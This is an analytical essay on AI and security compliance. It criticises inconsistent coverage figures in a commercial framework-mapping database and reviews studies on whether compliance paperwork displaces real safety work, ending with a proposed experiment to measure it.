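TheArtOfService sells access to a database of links between hundreds of frameworks. It describes the links as AI-assisted interpretations. Three of its pages show how hard it can be to tell a real difference between documents from a mistake. Two compare ISO/IEC 42001 with SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023* reports 16% coverage, while *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* reports 82%. The third, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, reports 1% coverage.

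| From | To | Coverage | "Controls mapped" in header | Gaps in header | Figures in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 42001 | 16% | 254 | 46 | 98 mapped and 222 gaps, out of 300 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SP 800-53 | 82% | 254 | 0 | 71 mapped and 17 gaps, out of 38 |
| NIST AI framework | ISO/IEC 23894 | 1% | 1 | 71 | 1 mapped and 71 gaps, out of 72 |

The difference between 16% and 82% is legitimate because the two documents differ so much in size. SP 800-53 has many detailed controls on subjects like network security that don't need repeating in a standard for managing AI. A difference in size also explains why Modulos's nine shared controls produced 31% and 8%.

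The specific figures are much less trustworthy. The first page gives coverage as 16%, but 98 of 300 controls is 33%, and its 98 mapped controls and 222 gaps add up to 320, not 300. The second page lists 71 of 38 controls as mapped, which is impossible. The count may cover the standard's clauses as well as the 38 controls in its annex, since the links shown start from clauses such as 4.1 and 10.2. The total would then be 88 and coverage 81%, close to the stated figure. The two pages also give different sizes for SP 800-53, with 300 controls on one and 1,014 on the other. The larger number probably includes the catalogue's optional control enhancements.

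The gap figures in the headers seem to come from subtracting the number of links from the number of controls, even though one control can have several links. The 254 "controls mapped" are links, and the first 20 shown for SP 800-53 belong to only eight controls. Subtracting 254 from that framework's 300 controls gives the 46 gaps in the header. For ISO/IEC 42001, 38 minus 254 is negative, which would explain the zero, and 72 minus 1 gives the 71 gaps on the third page. A compliance manager who saw "0 gaps" could conclude that the company had no more work to do.

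Some individual links are also doubtful. The database sensibly links the control on generating audit records to ISO/IEC 42001's control on event logs. But it also links that control to A.7, the whole group of controls on data for AI systems, which gives an engineer nothing specific to do.

The 1% figure probably reflects links missing from the database. The database contains only one link between NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 23894, on security, although both documents are about managing AI risk and NIST lists an official crosswalk between them. That crosswalk singles out a clause on communication as having no counterpart, which would make little sense if almost nothing else had one either.

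TheArtOfService says the percentages in its page headers count candidate links before any review. It sells reviewed tables for $299 per pair but had not published a reviewed figure for any of these pairs, explaining that "Reporting an unreviewed number would be worse than reporting none." By that standard, it should not show the three unreviewed percentages at the top of its pages.

The database could avoid part of the problem by distinguishing pairs that someone has compared and rejected from pairs that nobody has compared. OSCAL has a "no-relationship" value for the first case, and a company can use "not assessed" in its own library for the second. Someone using the database for the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 should label the 71 supposed gaps "not assessed" and begin with the official crosswalk.

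## Whether compliance work displaces safety work

A shared library or good software may save a compliance team many hours, but this makes an AI system safer only if somebody spends those hours on safety work. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where companies have been audited for decades. Compliance there takes a lot of expert time, and a fully compliant organisation can still have serious weaknesses. There is also some evidence that mandates help the weakest organisations. The studies did not track whether staff time moved between compliance and safety work, so they don't establish how much safety work compliance displaces.

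### The same team under two budgets

The argument that compliance work displaces safety work starts from a shortage of experts. At the software company from the earlier examples, perhaps three people understand the credit-scoring model well enough to find out why it rejects so many older applicants, and the same three have to answer the auditor's questions. Hiring a compliance officer only partly solves this, because the officer also has to ask them.

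Managers then make the shortage worse by rewarding what outsiders can see. An auditor will notice a missing report within a day, but a pattern of unfair rejections may go unnoticed for years. The White House cybersecurity office's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (ONCD, 2024) records this complaint from US trade bodies. The American Chemistry Council wrote that companies end up "diverting resources from essential cyber risk management programs" to compliance activities that may be less effective.

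The opposing argument is that a legal duty with a fine attached gives the head of validation a budget and a reason to delay a release. Without that duty, they have to compete with the sales team for money and usually have no power to stop a release. Writing things down can also improve the work, since a team that has to list the groups it compared may only then notice that it never compared age groups. Some companies would do no testing unless the law required it. Even industry accepts part of this argument. In the same consultation, the Aerospace Industries Association called it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate so that every organisation meets a minimum baseline.

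Both sides can be right, because the same increase in compliance work can reduce or increase safety work, depending on how many staff hours the company adds. Suppose the validation team has 400 hours a month and spends 200 on testing and fixing models, 80 on documentation and 120 on other work. A new rule adds 100 hours of documentation. If the company responds by hiring someone for 60 hours, the team has 460 hours, of which documentation takes 180 and other work 120. Testing and fixing drops to 160. If the company instead adds 120 hours because of the rule, testing and fixing rises to 220.

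Two teams could each spend 180 hours on documentation, even if one had lost 40 hours of safety work and the other had gained 20. A survey that asked only about compliance time would miss this difference.

### Measured and unmeasured tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out economists' standard model of the incentive problem. In the model, workers divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for the measured task, effort on the unmeasured one may fall, depending on how the tasks affect each other.

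A simplified version uses two tasks. The validators spend *d* hours a week on documentation, which the company rewards at a rate *a*, and *s* hours investigating the model, which nobody measures. They investigate anyway because they care about the result, and each hour of investigating is worth *m* to them. The burden of their effort is ½*d*² + ½*s*² + *kds*, where *k* is positive if an hour on one task makes the other more tiring or harder to fit in, and negative if it makes the other easier.

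The validators choose the hours that give them the most benefit after the cost of effort. This leads to two conditions, *d* + *ks* = *a* and *s* + *kd* = *m*, and solving them gives:

- *s* = (*m* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)
- *d* = (*a* − *km*) / (1 − *k*²)

The table sets *m* at 9 and raises the reward for documentation from 6 to 9.

| How the tasks interact | *k* | Documentation hours | Investigation hours |
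|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 2, rising to 6 | 8, falling to 6 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 6, rising to 9 | Stay at 9 |
| They support each other | −0.5 | 14, rising to 18 | 16, rising to 18 |

The same increase in the reward reduces investigation by two hours in the first row and increases it by two hours in the last. A narrative report that staff rewrite for each audience probably belongs in the first row, because nobody learns about the model by rewriting the report. A log of every test and its result could belong in the last row, because the next investigation starts from the log.

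The model also gives the best reward for documentation when a company cannot measure investigation at all, which is (*B₁* − *kB₂*) / (1 + *rσ*²(1 − *k*²)). Here *B₁* and *B₂* are what an extra hour of documentation and of investigation are worth to the company, *r* is how much the staff dislike risk, and *σ*² is how noisy the measurement is. If *k* is 0.5 and investigation is worth twice as much as documentation, the numerator is zero, so the company should not reward documentation at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good objective measures and workers who respond strongly to them.

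A regulator can't pay the validators a fixed wage, but it can influence *k*, for example by asking for the original test records instead of a new essay about them, or by accepting one report for several purposes. The model covers only half of the argument because it assumes a fixed number of validators. A law that leads the company to add validators can increase investigation even if the two tasks compete.

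### Full compliance with flawed standards

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what would go wrong if an organisation followed a security standard perfectly. Six researchers read three US standards line by line, with at least three researchers on each: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment-card industry's standard and one of the electricity grid's security standards. They kept an issue only if everyone who read that document agreed about it.

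The researchers found 148 issues and rated 28 of them high or extremely high risk. They then asked four experts to check 49 of them. Two were compliance officials in New York City's cyber command, one represented a member of the card industry's standards council, and the fourth had helped write the grid standards.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
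|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 issues they checked, but the results varied widely by area. They confirmed nearly all the tax and card issues but only one of nine for the grid, where the expert said that other standards in the same family fill many of the gaps. The 49 were also not a representative sample, because the researchers deliberately included most of the serious issues. About half of the checked issues were high risk or worse, compared with about a fifth of all 148. The 73% confirmation rate therefore can't be applied to the full list, though the experts did find many real problems.

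Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required staff to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Two clauses of the card standard added audit checks only for companies that had installed certain optional protections, so a company worried about fines had a reason not to install them.

These are mostly faults in the rules, and a company with unlimited staff would still have them if it did no more than the standards required. The closest the study comes to displacement is in its figures on preparation time:

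- New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for an inspection of how the city protects tax data.
- According to a card-industry assessor, companies typically assign one or two people full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection.
- According to the grid expert, organisations often prepare for a year.
- One of the partner organisations had 10% of its whole workforce on compliance alone.

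Some of this time did go to security work, as the assessor's figure shows. The people assigned before a card inspection were finishing repairs to weaknesses that earlier tests had found. Companies had put those repairs off until the inspection forced them to do the work. Supporters of compliance can fairly count that as a success. Critics can reply that a weakness left open until just before an inspection is open for most of the year, and that the standard set no deadline for fixing it.

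Passing an audit is also weak evidence that a company will stay secure in the following months. Auditors certified the retailer Target against the payment card standard in September 2013, and attackers stole data from the company that November.

Compliance does not always displace other work. New York City's cyber command had a board that reviewed every change to its systems and an automatic alert for unknown devices, though the tax standard required neither. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, later studied how organisations add their own measures where they think mandatory programmes fall short. An organisation that does this still has some capacity for work that auditors won't reward. But the grid expert had also audited facilities that did only what the standard required.

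### Hospitals that adopt security for show

Organisations can also buy the required tools without changing how they work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) call this symbolic adoption in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* and compare it to a house with an alarm sticker but no alarm. In substantive adoption, the organisation builds the practice into its daily routines.

Researchers followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded data breaches. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how the likelihood of a breach changed over time.

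Overall, hospitals with more security technologies were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This link grew stronger every year in the group they labelled symbolic but did not grow significantly in the substantive group. By 2013, for hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the predicted probability of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group.

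This evidence that security for show fails is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a model to infer the groups from the breaches. It is therefore no surprise that one group had a worse record than the other. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the tools, so the label "symbolic" still needs independent support.

Angst and colleagues looked for that support in the hospitals' characteristics. As they had predicted, hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and part of a small chain. Contrary to their prediction, teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the other group. Some of the estimates are very imprecise. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to more than 1,000.

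A small, old hospital might also have more breaches because it has less money or older computers, even if its staff take security seriously. Similarly, a hospital with more technologies may have better monitoring and simply discover more of its breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten.

The study is a good reason not to treat a purchase as evidence that a control works. It is weak evidence that compliance work displaces safety work, because it did not measure compliance work or how staff spent their time.

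### Voluntary and mandated spending

Another healthcare study bears more directly on the disagreement because it compares security spending with and without legal pressure. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated spending before a security failure from spending after one. The sample was 2,386 organisations with data from 2005 to 2009, according to a student's course notes on the article, Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

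Organisations that invested before a failure had fewer failures. Legal pressure weakened that benefit, so voluntary investment appeared to achieve more than mandated investment. This finding supports critics of compliance, but a second result in the appendix is evidence against their view.

In a check that used the estimated cost of the security tools, each unit of early investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower without legal pressure, but only about 1% lower with it. But for an organisation with no investment, legal pressure was associated with a 79% lower failure rate.

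| Early investment | Without legal pressure | With legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 units | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 20 units | 0.44 | 0.18 |

These figures are failure rates relative to an organisation with neither investment nor legal pressure, calculated from the coefficients in the appendix with later investment set to zero. In each row, organisations under legal pressure do better, but extra investment helps them much less than it helps organisations without that pressure. This is roughly what one would expect if a law secured the basics and left less for voluntary investment to improve.

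A less favourable explanation for the weaker benefit is that organisations under legal pressure may, as the course notes suggest, buy what the law lists without studying their own threats. The legal list would then displace the organisation's own analysis. The data can't distinguish the two explanations. The estimate of the weakening effect is also uncertain, at 0.032 with a standard error of 0.017, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Organisations under legal pressure may also have differed in other ways that made failures rarer.

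Another study by the same two researchers, using survey data from 2010 and 2012, gives some support to the idea of a legal minimum. Kroll (2014), a risk consultancy that helped produce the surveys, reports that compliance with mandates improved the protection of patient data among the worst hospitals, and that hospitals that regularly updated their security plan got far more from their spending. Kroll sells security services, so it has an interest in both conclusions, but they fit the pattern in the table.

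If AI companies behave like these hospitals, the average effect of a rule matters less than which companies it reaches. A mandatory bias test may help a company a great deal if it currently tests nothing, but one with a strong validation team may gain almost nothing and lose some of its experts' time to paperwork.

### Conflicting rules and the hours they take

Duplicated and inconsistent rules are the hardest part of compliance to defend, because they take time without raising the minimum standard. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020), a report from the US Congress's audit office, examined four federal agencies that share sensitive data with state governments, each with its own security rules and inspections. GAO compared the agencies' rules across 616 controls that require an agency to choose a specific value, such as how many failed logins lock an account.

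| Agency | Requirements | Values that conflicted with another agency's | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare and Medicaid | 281 | 139 | 49% |
| FBI | 118 | 72 | 61% |
| Tax authority | 220 | 131 | 60% |
| Social Security | 61 | 48 | 79% |

GAO uses "conflicting" to mean only that the four agencies' values differed, even where a state could obey all of them at once. For example, the agencies wanted states to keep audit records for ten years, one year, seven years, and three years (preferably seven). A state that kept everything for ten years would satisfy them all. Locking an account after three failed login attempts within two hours would also meet all four agencies' login rules.

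A common control library can therefore resolve many of these differences by adopting the strictest value. But some states will then store records nine years longer than one agency asked, and staff still have to find out which value is strictest. They also have to show the result to four sets of inspectors, because none of the agencies had a policy for coordinating inspections with the others.

GAO also surveyed the chief information security officers of US states and territories, and 50 of 55 replied. Of the 46 who answered a question about the effects of these differences, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and costs. One state official wrote that dealing with the differences left staff less able to focus on securing the state's data. This is a direct report of displacement, but from only one respondent, and the survey did not measure how much security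 work the state lost.

The most widely quoted estimate of compliance time is weaker still. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that was asking for fewer overlapping rules, told the White House consultation that many security chiefs in its sector report spending from 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. "Many" could mean a dozen or several hundred. ONCD states that its summary of the responses does not represent its own views.

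The figure, even if accurate, describes only security chiefs, whose job includes dealing with regulators. Their engineers may spend far less time on compliance. Some of the chiefs' compliance work is also security work. Suppose a chief spends 20 hours a week on compliance, including 12 spent reviewing who has access to sensitive systems. A good security chief would do that review anyway, so the rules displace at most eight hours of other work.

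Governments can reduce this burden without lowering the standard of protection. GAO made 12 recommendations and had closed 11 as implemented by February 2026. The FBI and the Social Security Administration removed many of the differences by bringing their rules closer to NIST's catalogue. IRS inspectors now check whether they can use another agency's results instead of repeating the work. GAO describes the savings for states as potential, which is fair, since closing a recommendation does not show that state staff saved any time.

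### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how an AI rule can fail without displacing much safety work. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

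The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked compliance with the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, both less than 5%.

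The law leaves employers to decide whether their software assists decisions enough to be covered. An employer that has posted nothing may be ignoring the law, may have decided that it does not apply, or may not use such software. An outsider cannot tell which, so the researchers call this result "null compliance" and do not conclude that the more than 370 employers that posted nothing were breaking the law. Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, because a company with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

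The New York State Comptroller, who audits city agencies, examined enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Almost none of this is displacement. An employer that did not commission an audit spent little on compliance, so the law can hardly have diverted its experts from better work. The remedy is a clearer definition and better enforcement, and cutting paperwork would make little difference.

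Displacement is more likely among employers that do comply. The law requires audits to compare candidates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age. Suppose an employer can afford one analysis a year and already suspects that its software rejects older candidates. It pays for the audit, publishes good ratios and postpones the age analysis until the next year. The law has displaced the age analysis if the employer would otherwise have paid for it that year. If the employer would otherwise have spent nothing, the law has added a useful test.

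### Telling displacement from other failures

The New York example shows why a diagnosis has to come before a remedy. Four different failures at the software company could all leave its older applicants unprotected:

| Failure | What happens | What the control mapping shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Validators rewrite a report for three audiences and postpone the investigation | Complete, with genuine evidence | Less duplicated work, or more staff |
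| Non-compliance | Nobody runs the required bias test | A missing report, if anyone checks | Enforcement |
| Poor rule | Validators run the required test, which leaves out age | Complete, with genuine evidence | A better rule |
| Fraud | A consultant writes up a test that nobody ran | Complete, with false evidence | Investigation and penalties |

Three of the four mappings look complete. An auditor can detect the fraud by asking for the raw data, the software version and the name of the person who ran the test. The displaced investigation and the poor rule are harder to detect because all the documents in the file are accurate.

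Unlike displacement, fraud saves staff time. A false certificate takes validators almost no work, which is part of its appeal to a company in a hurry. It can still lead to neglect later if managers believe the certificate and cancel the real test. Heavy paperwork may also make fraud more tempting, and software that accepts whatever a company declares makes it easier. But a regulator that responded to a fake report by shortening the form would be mistaking fraud for a workload problem.

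Stevens and colleagues mainly found poor security rules, and Angst and colleagues looked for security tools that organisations had bought but not used properly. Neither study shows that a company with less compliance work would do more for security, although people often cite both in arguments for reducing it.

### A study that could measure displacement

A good study would change the amount of paperwork but keep the safety requirements the same. Researchers could recruit teams that build high-risk AI systems and give a randomly chosen half help with documentation, such as a specialist who turns one set of test records into every report the team needs. The other teams would carry on as before and get the same help a year later, which would give them a reason to take part.

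The researchers would need to measure how staff spend their time. They could contact each person at random moments and ask what they are doing, because people asked at the end of the year would be guessing. They would sort the answers into safety work, work done only to demonstrate compliance, work that does both, and everything else. Running a bias test would count as both, and reformatting its results for a third audience would count only as compliance. The researchers should also record hiring and budgets, because a team could gain safety hours without losing compliance hours.

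The second is whether the systems become safer. Reported incidents are a poor measure because they are rare and a careful team may find and report more of them. Researchers could instead plant faults in test copies of the systems and count how many each team finds. For example, a fault might make a credit model reject applicants over 65 too often. The faults should include some that no law requires teams to look for, because displacement would leave those undiscovered.

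Suppose teams normally find half of the planted faults, and the share found varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers would need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. If they also tested every team before the study, and those results had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, they would need only about 32 teams in each group.

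The pattern of results would separate the explanations:

- If the helped teams spend more time on safety and find more faults, the paperwork had been displacing useful work.
- If they save time but find no more faults, the company may have moved the hours to new features, or the extra safety work may have achieved little. The time records would show which.
- If they find fewer faults, writing the reports had probably been helping them to understand their systems.

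This experiment would measure the effect of paperwork, not the law behind it. To test whether a mandate brings in money and staff, researchers would have to compare companies that a new rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't. Because the EU has delayed its high-risk duties until December 2027, researchers could start recording hours and planted-fault results now at credit-scoring companies and at companies whose AI tools fall outside the high-risk list, then see how the two groups change. They would have to start early because some companies will prepare a year ahead and others in the last month.

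A cheaper study could use changes that have already happened in the United States. The IRS revised its security rules for states in December 2021, and the FBI made a major revision to its own in September 2023. State tax departments handle IRS data, and police departments handle FBI data. If simpler rules free up time, compliance hours in tax departments should have fallen relative to those in police departments between the two dates, and the gap should have narrowed afterwards. Many states run security for both departments from one central office, so researchers would have to choose states that keep separate teams and time records.
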